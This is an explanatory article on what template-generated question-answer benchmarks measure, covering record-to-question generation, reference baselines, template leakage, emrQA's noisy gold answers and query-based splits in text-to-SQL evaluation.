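# What Question-Answer Benchmarks Generated from Templates over Structured Records Measure

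## How questions are generated from records, and what a score is compared with

A question-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to test and compare AI systems. People write some benchmarks by hand, but a computer program usually generates the large medical ones. The program takes values from a structured source, such as a hospital database, a set of labels for an X-ray or a coded report, puts them into fixed question patterns, and computes each answer from the same source. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2023), in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 47 papers on questions about patient records and found that essentially all the large datasets in that field were made this way.

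A template is a question pattern with gaps, called slots. The record is the structured source from which a program computes the gold answer, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The system under test is normally given the evidence rather than the record. The evidence is the material the system should consult to answer, such as an X-ray, a doctor's note or a heart trace. The record and the evidence are the same only when the questions are about a database.

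A well-known early example from outside medicine is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), which contains almost a million generated questions about computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Software drew each picture from a record of the objects' shapes, sizes, colours, materials and positions, so the record was exactly right. In medical benchmarks, the image exists first and a person or a program derives the record from it, so the record can contain mistakes.

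### From a record to a question

Suppose that a patient, P17, has a chest X-ray, and that a radiologist writes of it: "Opacity at the left base. No pneumothorax." (An opacity is a patch that looks whiter than healthy lung. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked in between the lung and the chest wall.) A labelling program turns this report into a record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Patient | P17 |
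| View | frontal |
| Left lung, opacity | present |
| Left lung, pneumothorax | absent |
| Right lung, opacity | absent |
| Right lung, pneumothorax | absent |

The question generator picks this record and then a template, such as "Is there {finding} in the {region}?" *EHRXQA* (Bae, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same wording for a large set of chest X-ray questions. The generator then fills the slots with values that the record covers, so "opacity" and "left lung" give "Is there opacity in the left lung?" The same template yields three more questions from this tiny record. Real records are larger. Each image that Bae and colleagues prepared has 563 pairings of a finding with a body part, and each pairing could become a question.

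Each template has a short program that computes the gold answer from the record, and nobody looks at the X-ray at this step. For the question about opacity in the left lung, the program looks up the matching cell, finds "present" and returns "yes". For "Is there {finding} in both lungs?", the program checks two cells and returns "yes" only if both hold "present", so the gold answer for P17 and opacity is "no".

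Some ways of filling a template produce bad questions. "What is the finding in the right lung?" presupposes a finding that P17's record lacks. Johnson and colleagues searched for fillings that avoided two faults. A question about the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" is ill-posed if several cubes stand there, and degenerate if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere isn't needed to identify it. Within each family of related questions, they also rejected some candidates so that the possible answers were about equally common. This balancing matters more in medicine because most findings are absent from most images, so without it the answer to nearly every question about whether a finding is present would be "no".

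Builders then reword the question to sound more natural, for example "Does the left lung show any opacity?" They now mostly use a language model to paraphrase the template with its slots still in place, so that one paraphrase serves thousands of questions. A paraphrase that seems harmless can reverse the correct answer. For example, "Is the left lung clear?" changes it from "yes" to "no", while the stored gold answer stays the same. Bae and colleagues told the model to preserve the answer, and they also reviewed the paraphrases by hand for their questions about patient databases.

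Finally, P17's questions go into the training set or the test set. In practice, builders often make this split before generating any questions, so that one patient's images cannot end up in both sets.

### Why builders use templates

The most obvious reason to generate questions from templates is that experts' time is expensive, and writing and answering good clinical questions takes clinicians. Bardhan and colleagues describe how builders reduce this expense by reusing labels that experts had already produced for other purposes, such as marking every drug name in a set of notes. A clinician may still check the templates, but checking seventy of them takes an afternoon, far less time than checking several hundred thousand questions. However, a mistake in one template's program is repeated in every question that the template produces.

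Privacy is another reason to generate questions by program. Builders of other datasets can hire large numbers of people online to write and answer questions, but Bae and colleagues did not, because the data were sensitive and the labelling needed specialist knowledge. Laws and data agreements also restrict who may share patient data, but a builder can publish the generating program without the data. Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) took this approach for part of *NeuroQA*, a dataset of questions about brain scans. They published 19,262 question-answer pairs outright, and for another 37,691 they released a program that rebuilds the identical pairs for any researcher who obtains the restricted scans.

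That is possible because the same record, program and random seed always produce the same question and gold answer. A panel of doctors can't guarantee that consistency, but consistency doesn't show that the record was right.

Templates also let researchers control what each question tests. Johnson and colleagues knew whether each of their questions involved counting, comparing or finding an object by its position, so they could report which kinds of question a system failed on instead of a single total. They could also check that the answers couldn't be predicted from the questions alone. A system that saw only the questions scored about 12.5% on colours and about 50% on sizes, which matches random guessing among eight colours and two sizes.

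### Reference scores

To interpret an accuracy of 88%, we need to know what a system could score without doing the task. For example, a benchmark might have 200 questions, 100 from each of two templates. For template A, "Is there {finding} in the {region}?", the gold answer is "no" to 80 questions and "yes" to 20. For template B, "Is this a frontal or a lateral view?", the gold answer is "frontal" to 90 questions and "lateral" to 10.

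| Reference score | Rule | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Guess between the two possible answers | 100 on average | 50% |
| Overall majority | Always answer "frontal", the commonest answer in the set | 90 | 45% |
| Majority per template | Answer "no" to A and "frontal" to B | 80 + 90 = 170 | 85% |

Always giving the most common answer overall, "frontal", scores below chance because "frontal" is never the right answer to a question about a finding. Almost any system looks good compared with this baseline. A system that scores 88% is 43 points above it and 38 above chance, but only 3 points, or six questions, above a rule that doesn't use the image. On 200 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 2.3 points, so the six-question difference could be luck.

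The majority per template uses only the template a question came from. A text-only baseline, the score of a system that is given the full question and any answer options but no image, can be higher because the words in the slots also help predict the answer. Suppose that 25 of template A's questions ask about opacity, a common finding, and the answer to 15 of these is "yes". The other 75 ask about rarer findings, and the answer to 70 of these is "no". Answering "yes" for opacity and "no" for everything else gets 85 of template A's questions right instead of 80. The total rises to 175 out of 200, or 87.5%, so the system with 88% is ahead by one question.

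A majority score is calculated from the answers alone, but a text-only score also depends on which system the tester uses and how. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions about images without the images. The models scored higher when the prompt did not mention that the image was missing than when it told them to guess. Training raised the score further. A small language model trained on one chest X-ray benchmark's questions, without the images, outscored every image-reading model in the comparison. A low text-only score from an untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the questions contain no usable cues.

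Papers also label their baselines differently. Abbasi and colleagues report a "text-only" score of 49.4% on their brain-scan questions, against 39.5% for chance, which is the average of 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Their "text-only" score is a per-template majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent answer for each template. A language model trained on the questions might do better.

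None of these comparisons shows how a particular system reached its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *MedQA-MM* with exam-style medical questions, which differ from template questions but present the same difficulty. Across 13 set-ups of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.63% with all the material provided, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with the answer options alone. The image added fewer than nine points, but the models may still have used it in the full test for questions they could also have guessed. A correct answer could therefore have come from using the image or from guessing, and the total score counts both the same.

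Splitting the total score by gold answer helps a little. On template A, a system that always answers "no" scores 80%. A system that inspects each X-ray and gets one in five wrong, whether or not the finding is present, also scores 80%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, is 50% for the first system and 80% for the second.

Learning to give a template's usual answer is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as actual use. In one of its examples, a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that appears on the scan, and combined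 this with how common pneumonia was there. An ordinary test could not have exposed this, because when training and test cases come from the same source, any regularity that helps in training also helps in the test, and the shortcut scores the same as the intended rule. Distinguishing the two requires test cases that differ from the training cases in a way that makes the shortcut fail.

### What training and test questions share

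Most template benchmarks include training questions, which developers can use to fine-tune a model (train it further) before testing it. The meaning of the test score then depends on how the builder separated the training questions from the test questions. This separation matters much less in a zero-shot test, where the model is not fine-tuned on the training questions.

Benchmarks usually divide their questions by patient, or by document where the evidence is text, so all of P17's questions go into the same set. Otherwise the same X-ray could appear in both training and test, and a system could recall the answer. Abbasi and colleagues divide their scans this way, so that no person appears in more than one set. The test images are then new, but the templates, their wordings, the values that fill the slots, and how often each template has the answer "no" are the same as in training. This division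 therefore doesn't lower the score of a system that learned in training to answer "no" to template A.

A benchmark builder can also keep some wordings only for the test set. The training set might contain "Is there opacity in the left lung?" and the test set "Does the left lung show any opacity?" *ECG-QA* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about heart traces, does this and also divides the data by patient. Its test wordings are absent from training but come from the same templates. The score then shows whether a system can handle new phrasing. However, a system that recognises two phrasings as the same question can still give the usual answer, and current language models recognise such rephrasings easily.

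The strictest of the common divisions is by template. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* for systems that translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They replaced every name and number in each query with a placeholder, grouped the queries that then became identical, and put each group, with all its English questions, on one side of the division. They argue that under the older division, a system need only recognise which known query a question calls for and fill in the names. In their university example, a system that has learned from one question to list a professor's courses, and from another to list the courses held on Fridays, should be able to list that professor's Friday courses, but the older division hardly tests this.

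A benchmark has template leakage when the same templates occur in training and test, so that learning the patterns raises the test score. A template split removes this leakage, but the same images may still appear in both sets unless the builder also separates patients. Slot values usually recur too, as do patterns introduced by the person or program that made the records. Overall answer frequencies also carry over. If "no" is the usual answer to most questions about findings, a system that has learned this from the training templates will do well on a new template such as "Is there {finding} in both lungs?" without using the image.

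### What accuracy estimates

Accuracy on a template benchmark is a weighted average. If a share *w* of the questions comes from a given template, and the system agrees with the record on a share *a* of those, that template contributes *w* × *a* to the total. Suppose half the questions come from template A and half from template B. A system that agrees with the record on 80% of A and 98% of B scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 98 = 89%. If the builder had drawn only a tenth of the questions from template B, the same system would score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 98 = 81.8%, even though it performs just as well on each template. Accuracy therefore estimates agreement with the record, averaged over the mix of templates that the builder chose. This can differ from what a hospital wants to know, because the record may be wrong or the mix may not match the questions its staff ask.

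A record can be wrong about the patient. P17's radiologist wrote nothing about opacity in the right lung, and the labelling program entered "absent". If a faint opacity is there, a system that sees it and answers "yes" is marked wrong, while one that always answers "no" is marked right. Errors like this set a label ceiling, the highest score that the gold answers allow. If 5% of the gold answers to yes/no questions are wrong, a system that is always right about the patient scores 95%. A system that has learned the labelling program's error patterns from the training set could score higher while being right less often. Bae and colleagues expect the highest attainable score on their X-ray questions to be below 100% because even radiologists do not read chest X-rays perfectly. A record can also be correct when the image doesn't provide enough evidence for the answer. Abbasi and colleagues take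 some answers from clinical examinations, such as a rating of dementia severity, which nobody can read off a brain scan with certainty.

The builder's questions also differ from those that people ask. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues compared database questions from several sources. In the largest set, the program-generated WikiSQL, more than half of some 80,000 questions shared a single query pattern. All of WikiSQL needed only 488 patterns, while a set of 5,280 questions that users had asked a flight-booking service needed 751. The users' questions also required combining several tables more often. A high score on WikiSQL is therefore little evidence that a system can answer these harder questions, since WikiSQL contains hardly any of them.

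Balancing the answers protects a benchmark against constant guessing but widens this gap, which is easy to overlook because accuracy can stay the same. Suppose 2 in 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and a system answers correctly for 90% of those that do and 90% of those that do not. Its accuracy is 90% both on ordinary X-rays and on a benchmark with equal numbers of X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. On the benchmark, 90% of its "yes" answers are right. Among 1,000 ordinary X-rays, it answers "yes" correctly 18 times and wrongly 98 times, so about five out of six of its "yes" answers are wrong.

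## emrQA: questions about clinical notes

Doctors record much of what they learn about a patient in free text, such as progress notes and discharge summaries. *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) was the first large benchmark of questions about such notes. A system receives one note and a question, and usually has to copy out the passage that answers it. emrQA became the most popular benchmark in its field. Bardhan and colleagues found 11 studies up to September 2023 that used it, and no more than three that used any other set of questions about patient records. emrQA's weaknesses are also better known than those of most benchmarks, because *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) analyzed it in detail.

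### From an annotation to a gold answer

The record behind emrQA comes from i2b2, a series of research challenges in which teams worked on hospital notes that experts had annotated, for example by marking every drug and its dose. Pampari and colleagues took the answers from these annotations. They collected 976 questions by polling physicians at the US Veterans Administration, 5,696 questions that medical experts had written about 71 patients' records, and 15 questions from an older study. Software replaced the medical terms with slots and experts corrected the results, which left 680 templates.

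A physician then gave each template a logical form, a formal statement of the information requested. The logical form for "What is the dosage of {medication}?" amounts to "find the entry for this drug and return its dosage". The 680 templates needed only 94 logical forms, an average of about seven templates per form, because doctors ask for the same fact in many ways. For example, "How was the {problem} managed?" and "What was done to correct the patient's {problem}?" share a logical form.

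One note in emrQA contains an instruction to take 25mg of hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, every day. An annotator had marked the drug's name as a medication and "25mg" as its dosage. The generating program put the drug's name into a dosage template to produce the question "What was the dosage prescribed of hydrochlorothiazide?" and used the linked dosage annotation to locate the answer. The gold answer is the entire line containing "25mg". That line begins with a heading, gives the doses of two drugs and breaks off at "daily for your", before "blood pressure". Pampari and colleagues chose whole lines because clinicians need a fact's context to make decisions with it.

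The annotations do not contain answers to all the questions that doctors had asked. For example, none contains the answer to "How much does the patient smoke?", so the program produced that question and its logical form without an answer. A score on emrQA covers only the 53% of question types that have answers.

The two largest subsets are Medication, built from annotations of drugs and their details, and Relation, built from annotations that link problems, tests and treatments. Yue and colleagues used both after removing answers longer than 20 words.

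| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 222,957 | 904,592 |
| Templates | 80 | 139 |
| Notes | 261 | 423 |
| Average questions per note | 854 | 2,139 |
| Average words per note | 1,063 | 889 |

Together the two subsets contain more than 1.1 million questions about fewer than 700 notes. In Relation, the average note has more than twice as many questions as words. Pampari and colleagues report only 141,243 question-answer pairs for Relation and 455,837 for all of emrQA. Removing long answers can only lower a count, so the two groups must have counted differently or used different versions.

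### What an expert would score

Researchers usually report two scores on emrQA. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to the gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the system returned. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

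The score for a whole test set is the average over its questions.

For example, one question asks for the current dose of Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The gold answer is the line "MEDS: K-Dur 20 BID, Nexium 20, lasix 160 BID", in which BID means twice a day. The answer "lasix 160 BID" gives the correct dose, but its exact match score is zero and its F1 is 50%. All three of its words are in the gold answer, so its precision is 100%, but the gold answer has nine words, so its recall is 33%. The system that Yue and colleagues tested answered just "BID", which is useless to a doctor but still has an F1 of 20%.

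To measure the quality of the gold answers, Yue and colleagues had medical experts mark the right answers in the notes for 50 questions from each subset. They then scored the experts' answers against the gold answers. The experts reached an F1 of 74.7% and an exact match of 26% on Medication, and an F1 of 95.4% and an exact match of 92% on Relation.

Medication does so much worse because many sentences in its notes span several lines, so a line is often a fragment. One question asks whether the patient has ever been on Flagyl, an antibiotic. The right answer is "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but the gold answer lacks the first four words and includes an irrelevant remark that the patient had no fever by discharge. Yue and colleagues tried to repair such answers with software that finds sentence boundaries, with little success.

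The best system Yue and colleagues tested was DocReader, a neural network from 2017 that is tiny by current standards. Its F1 was 70.5% on Medication, 4.2 points below the experts, and 94.9% on Relation, half a point below them. The researchers concluded that there was little room for improvement.

Pampari and colleagues had earlier tested the same network on emrQA and obtained an F1 of 60.6%, against 78.8% on *SQuAD*, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. They took the gap as a sign that clinical notes are hard to read. But if an expert who answers every Medication question correctly scores only about 75%, a low score is weak evidence that the notes are hard to read. Their scoring rules and mix of questions were also different, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

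DocReader's mistakes also suggest that the answer key was the main problem. Yue and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from each subset, all of which had failed the exact-match test. About the key information, 78% of the Medication answers and 66% of the Relation answers were right and differed from the gold answer only in where they began or ended. Other answers failed because the question was ambiguous, the gold answer was wrong, or the gold answers left out a correct passage. Together with the harmless differences in length, these benchmark faults accounted for 90% of the sampled failures in each subset.

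The experts' scores are only a rough estimate of the label ceiling. With 50 questions, the standard error of the 26% exact match is about six points. A trained system can also beat the experts by learning where the lines tend to break, and Yue and colleagues' appendix contains a likely example. When they gave DocReader only the section of the note that held the answer, about 100 words on average, its F1 on Medication rose to 77.1% and its exact match to 33.5%. Both are above the experts' scores, but they don't show that DocReader understands clinical notes better than a clinician. Once scores are near the experts' level, a further gain may come from better reading or from better imitation of the line breaks, and we can't tell which from F1 alone.

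### Matching words

In the same samples of 50, the key phrase of the question also appeared in the gold answer for 96% of the Medication questions and all of the Relation questions. This is because the program fills the slot in the question with a phrase that an annotator marked in the note, and the gold answer is usually the line that contains this phrase. A system can therefore answer many questions correctly by finding the line that repeats the drug or disease in the question.

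A text-only baseline would not reveal this shortcut, because a system without the note has nothing to copy from and would score close to zero. Answering emrQA's questions requires the note, but often only a search of it, which is much less than the reading comprehension the benchmark is meant to test.

Matching words can sometimes even score higher than understanding the note. A few lines before the gold line, the note about hydrochlorothiazide also says that the patient went home on "HCTZ 25mg daily", using a common abbreviation for the drug. A system that searches for "hydrochlorothiazide" finds the gold line, while one that recognizes the abbreviation might reasonably choose the earlier line and lose most of the marks. The Medication annotations do not link different names for the same thing, so the generating program could not collect every valid answer. Pampari and colleagues checked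 a sample of 105 questions from all of emrQA and found that 6% had other possible answers that the benchmark did not include.

None of this proves that DocReader relied on word matching, because a drug can occur on many lines of a note and a system still has to choose among them. The most direct test would be to score a simple program that returns the line sharing the most words with the question, but Yue and colleagues did not report one. They did create 125,338 altered test questions by replacing medical terms in the Relation questions with synonyms, much as one might replace "Flagyl" with its generic name, metronidazole. DocReader's F1 on these was around 5% higher when they added information from UMLS, a large database of medical terms. It seems that the version without UMLS had trouble once the words no longer matched. The evidence would be stronger if they had also shown that adding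 UMLS made no difference on the original questions.

Word matching may also explain why two estimates of the role of medical knowledge differ. Pampari and colleagues judged that 39% of their 105 sampled questions required medical or general knowledge. Yue and colleagues found that a lack of such knowledge might explain only 2% of DocReader's failures, or one in each sample of 50. The two figures measure different things, since a system can answer a question judged to require knowledge by finding a repeated word. The system may also have learned some medical associations in training. Either way, a high score on emrQA is weak evidence that a system knows medicine.

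*XAIQA* (2023), a paper on generating extra training questions, also describes many Relation examples as direct string matches. Its researchers built a harder subset of questions that share few words with the text, to test whether systems could answer without such matches.

### Training on a fraction of the questions

When a single note has 2,000 questions, many must be near-duplicates. Yue and colleagues tested how many questions a system needs for training. They divided each subset by note, with about 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, so the test notes were new to the system but the templates were the same. They trained DocReader on random samples of the training questions, from 5% to 60% of Medication and from 1% to 15% of Relation. DocReader did about as well with 20% of the Medication questions or 5% of the Relation questions as it did with all of them.

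| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Training notes | 182 | 296 |
| All training questions | 154,684 | 621,428 |
| Share that was enough | 20% | 5% |
| Questions in that share | about 30,900 | about 31,100 |
| Questions per note in that share | about 170 | about 105 |

The result shows that most of the questions about any one note are redundant. Paraphrasing alone would produce much of this effect. If each fact in a note has seven questions, one for each wording, a random 20% sample keeps at least one question about 79% of the facts (1 − 0.8⁷), so a system trained on the sample loses a lot of repetition but few facts. A 5% sample covers only 30% of the facts by the same calculation, so the result for Relation suggests that the facts also resemble one another, at least for answering these templates.

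The experiment doesn't show that a small training set is enough to learn to read clinical notes. In both subsets, the sufficient share still held about 31,000 questions, an average of several hundred per template. Yue and colleagues also sampled questions within each note, so every training note stayed in. DocReader trained on fewer questions per note, but the notes covered as many patients, doctors and writing styles as before.

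Training DocReader on all the questions about 5 per cent of the Relation training notes would show whether the variety of notes matters. This sample would contain about 15 notes and, again, roughly 31,000 questions. If DocReader did much worse with it than with 105 questions about each of 296 notes, the variety would matter. This is the more useful experiment for a hospital that wants to train its own system, because a program can generate extra questions at almost no cost, but an expert must annotate every extra note.

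The levelling-off also depends on the test. On Medication, DocReader stopped improving a few points below the experts' score, so it may have learned something from the extra questions that the test could not detect because its gold answers were so noisy. The test questions also came from the training templates, so the experiment could not detect any benefit for unfamiliar questions. The same caution applies to learning curves on medical images.

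### Fifty questions about other notes

Yue and colleagues ran a small test of unfamiliar questions. Their medical experts wrote 50 questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients that emrQA had not used, and marked the answers. Twelve filled emrQA templates with medical terms absent from the training set, as in "How was the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis made?" Another 21 paraphrased existing templates, and the remaining 17 asked for something new, such as which chemotherapy drugs the patient was receiving. The researchers tested DocReader and ClinicalBERT, a language model that had been trained on clinical text before emrQA.

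| Questions | Number | DocReader F1 | ClinicalBERT F1 | DocReader exact matches | ClinicalBERT exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known template | 12 | 71.6% | 73.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Paraphrased template | 21 | 57.3% | 62.0% | 8 | 8 |
| New question | 17 | 35.4% | 48.8% | 5 | 4 |
| All new questions | 50 | 53.3% | 60.2% | 20 (40%) | 19 (38%) |
| emrQA Relation test set | 181,464 | 94.9% | 93.1% | 87% | 85% |

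The overall drop is far too large to be chance. With 20 exact matches out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for DocReader runs from about 28% to 54%, well below its 87% on emrQA. So a score of 95% on emrQA's test set does not predict the score on new expert-written questions about another hospital database.

Yue and colleagues also concluded that the systems do worse on questions that differ more from emrQA. The averages fall in that order for both systems, but the groups are small. DocReader matched 7 of the 12 known-template answers exactly and 5 of the 17 new ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The confidence intervals, 32% to 81% and 13% to 53%, overlap widely. F1 uses more information than exact match and might separate the groups better, but testing that would require per-question scores, which the paper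 does not give.

The cause of the drop is also unclear, because several things changed at once. The 12 questions from known templates had familiar patterns, but the notes and medical terms were new and experts had marked the answers. DocReader still lost 23 points of F1 on these questions and ClinicalBERT lost 20, more than half of each system's total drop. Testing new questions on emrQA's own notes would show the effect of the questions alone, but this comparison is missing.

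Part of the loss could come from the answer key, since the experts had no reason to mark whole lines. This effect is probably small here because the systems had trained on Relation, where the lines are mostly complete sentences and the experts' answers agreed closely with the gold answers.

The choice of notes probably affected the scores. DocReader beat ClinicalBERT by almost two points on emrQA, but on the 50 new questions it was seven points behind on F1, although it had one more exact match. Yue and colleagues suggest that ClinicalBERT had an advantage because it had already been trained on text from MIMIC-III. With only 50 questions, the reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to use emrQA scores to choose between two systems for another hospital.

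Both systems were apparently trained on only 5% of the Relation questions, since Yue and colleagues used that sample in their later experiments. They did not test whether adding the other 95%, which made no difference on emrQA, would have helped with the new questions.

Pampari and colleagues' original paper has better evidence about the effect of wording. In its second task, a system translates a question into its logical form without reading a note. The researchers divided the data in two ways, each with more than 250,000 test questions. A small neural network got 42.7% right when the same templates could occur in training and test, but 22.4% when the researchers kept some of the paraphrased templates for the test set. A simple program that looked for an identical template in the training data fell from 31.6% to 0.3%. Only the wording changed, so template leakage roughly doubled the network's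 score. This task differs from answering questions about notes, and current language models handle rephrasing far better than a 2018 network. Still, the result supports what Yue and colleagues suspected, and researchers who work on database questions use a stricter version of this test.

### Results since 2020

Later researchers mostly used emrQA to compare larger language models fine-tuned on its training questions. *A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GatorTron, which was trained on more than 90 billion words, most of them from notes at University of Florida Health. The largest version has 8.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 80 times as many as ClinicalBERT. *A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GatorTronS,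 a smaller version trained on artificial notes generated by another language model.

| | Medication F1 | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on 50 questions from each subset | 74.7% | 95.4% |
| ClinicalBERT | 69.1% | 93.1% |
| DocReader | 70.5% | 94.9% |
| DocReader, given only the relevant section | 77.1% | 95.0% |
| GatorTron, largest version | 74.1% | 97.2% |
| GatorTronS, best result on each subset | 72.8% | 97.3% |

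Yang and colleagues present the gains as progress in medical question answering, and some of the improvement probably does come from better reading. But the largest GatorTron matches the experts on Medication and outscores them on Relation, where further gains are hard to interpret. Relation also no longer separates very different models, since GatorTronS does equally well with about a twenty-fifth as many parameters and training on artificial notes. Peng and colleagues took such results as evidence that artificial notes are useful for training. That may be true, but the Relation scores are weak evidence for it because nearly every strong model scores about 97%.

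Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, found a similar plateau with larger models. They fine-tuned six models with 13 to 70 billion parameters on emrQA, and four of them got the same F1 of 75.1%, which suggests that scores on the benchmark had reached a ceiling. They do not state which subset they used, so this figure cannot be compared with the others.

In their zero-shot tests, where models had no training on emrQA, the best F1 was 34.6%, less than half the fine-tuned score. Much of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from learning the answer format rather than learning to read clinical notes. As the Lasix example shows, a system that gives a short, correct answer can lose half the marks for not returning the whole line, and only training on emrQA would teach it to do so. Xie and colleagues blame many of the low zero-shot scores across their medical tasks on the form of the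 models' responses. To separate the two effects, one could have clinicians judge the zero-shot answers or give the models a few examples of the expected format.

Results for the leading commercial models are scarce. Xie and colleagues did not run ChatGPT or GPT-4 on emrQA because privacy rules prevented them from sending patients' notes to those services. Albassam (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Interactive Clinical Question Answering System*, tested three OpenAI models without fine-tuning on 4,000 questions from a reformatted version of emrQA. o3-mini did best, with 62.4% on a measure that the paper calls exact match but that is much more lenient than the usual one, because it measures how similar two answers are letter by letter. On word overlap, o3-mini scored 50.0% and GPT-4o 46.4%. These models are now well behind the best available. A stronger model might not score much higher without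 training on emrQA, because it could not work out from medical knowledge that it should return a whole line that breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

Bardhan and colleagues criticise emrQA's questions as repetitive and not very realistic. The first criticism is clearly right, but the second needs some qualification. In 2021 Yue and other researchers published a successor, CliniQG4QA, with 1,287 questions about 36 MIMIC-III notes. Experts wrote 312 of these, and a model generated the other 975 for people to check. In a sample of 100 of the experts' questions, 54 fitted emrQA's templates. This is not surprising, because the templates came from doctors' questions. The overlap suggests that many of emrQA's question patterns are reasonable, and that its worst problems are the repetition and the gold answers.

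Newer benchmarks tend to have fewer questions, more expert checking and more text for each patient. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, note that each emrQA question concerns a single document, whereas a doctor may need facts from several. They tested models on four other datasets, including CliniQG4QA, and used only question-answer pairs that clinical experts had written or checked. They also ran each model without the notes to see how much it could answer from memory. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) departs further from emrQA's format by using conversations of several questions about a patient's successive discharge summaries.

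## Questions over databases: when training and test share templates

Hospitals keep diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in database tables, and staff who want to search these tables freely need to know SQL. A text-to-SQL system translates a question in ordinary English into an SQL query, which the database then runs to produce the answer. For "What is the method for ingestion of danazol?", which asks about a hormone drug, a correct query is:

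`SELECT DISTINCT route FROM prescriptions WHERE drug = 'danazol'`

The database selects the rows for danazol from the prescriptions table and lists each route, such as by mouth, once. Recent benchmarks mostly use execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the gold query.

The database is both the record and the evidence here, so there is no separate image or note to misread. A text-only baseline would also reveal little, since many systems write the query from the question alone, or from the question and a list of tables and columns. The important shortcut is to recognise a question as one of a familiar set and reuse its query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a system that can only do this and compared it with systems that can, in principle, write new queries.

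### A system that only fills slots

The slot-filling system turns every training query into a template by replacing names and numbers with slots. For each test question, a small neural network picks one of these templates and marks the words that belong in its slots. If the training set contains "For next semester, who is teaching EECS 123?", the system can answer "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" by choosing the same template and inserting the new course. It can't produce a query whose template wasn't in the training set.

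The neural models in the comparison can combine parts of known queries into new ones. The researchers' strongest network writes a query piece by piece and can copy words from the question. The two published systems are Dong and Lapata's, which builds the query as a tree, and Iyer and colleagues', which adds paraphrases to its training data.

The researchers tested each system on eight datasets, using both the usual split by question, which lets the same query template occur in training and test, and their split by query, which does not. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy in per cent under the question split, then the query split. The last column shows what the slot-filler would score under the question split if it always chose the right template and filled it correctly.

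| Dataset | Slot-filler | Copying network | Dong and Lapata | Iyer and colleagues | Slot-filler's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 46 / 2 | 41 / 1 | 100 |
| ATIS (flights) | 46 / 0 | 51 / 32 | 46 / 23 | 45 / 17 | 69 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57 / 0 | 71 / 20 | 62 / 31 | 66 / 40 | 78 |
| Restaurants | 95 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 8 | 100 |
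| Scholar (publications) | 52 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 44 / 6 | 44 / 3 | 84 |
| Academic (publications) | 0 / 0 | 81 / 74 | 63 / 54 | 76 / 70 | 11 |
| IMDB (films) | 0 / 0 | 26 / 9 | 6 / 2 | 10 / 4 | 47 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 1 / 0 | 12 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 25 |

Two simpler versions of the copying network did no better than it, apart from one point on GeoQuery.

Under the question split, the slot-filler averages 66% on the first five datasets, four points below the copying network and above both published systems, which average about 60%. On Advising, it beats every network. A good score under the question split is therefore not evidence that a system can compose a query. Under the query split, the slot-filler must score zero, and the networks' averages fall to between 12% and 15%.

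On Advising's query split, 675 of the copying network's 705 outputs were wrong answers that matched queries elsewhere in the dataset, with at most the names changed. The network behaved much like the slot-filler, although its design did not require it to. On ATIS it recombined more. It got 111 of 347 queries right, and only 68 of its wrong answers were queries that belonged to other questions.

In the last three datasets, most questions have their own query. The slot-filler fails on these datasets even under the question split. The networks do badly on IMDB and Yelp but well on Academic, where the copying network loses only seven points under the query split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that the networks do well on Academic because its questions are so regular. Each begins with "return me", names the desired information and then adds any conditions, so a network can learn what each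 part contributes to the query.

### What the difference between the splits measures

Both splits use the same questions and databases and differ only in how they divide the questions between training and test. A system that could compose queries would score about the same on both. The drop in score between them is therefore an estimate of how much template leakage adds to the usual score. The slot-filler loses its entire score, while the copying network loses all 70 points on Advising and 19 of its 51 on ATIS.

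Understanding names is a separate skill, and difficulty with it does not explain the loss on the query split. Marking the names in the questions in advance raised the accuracy of one of the simpler networks from 29% to 88% on Advising's question split, but it stayed at zero on the query split.

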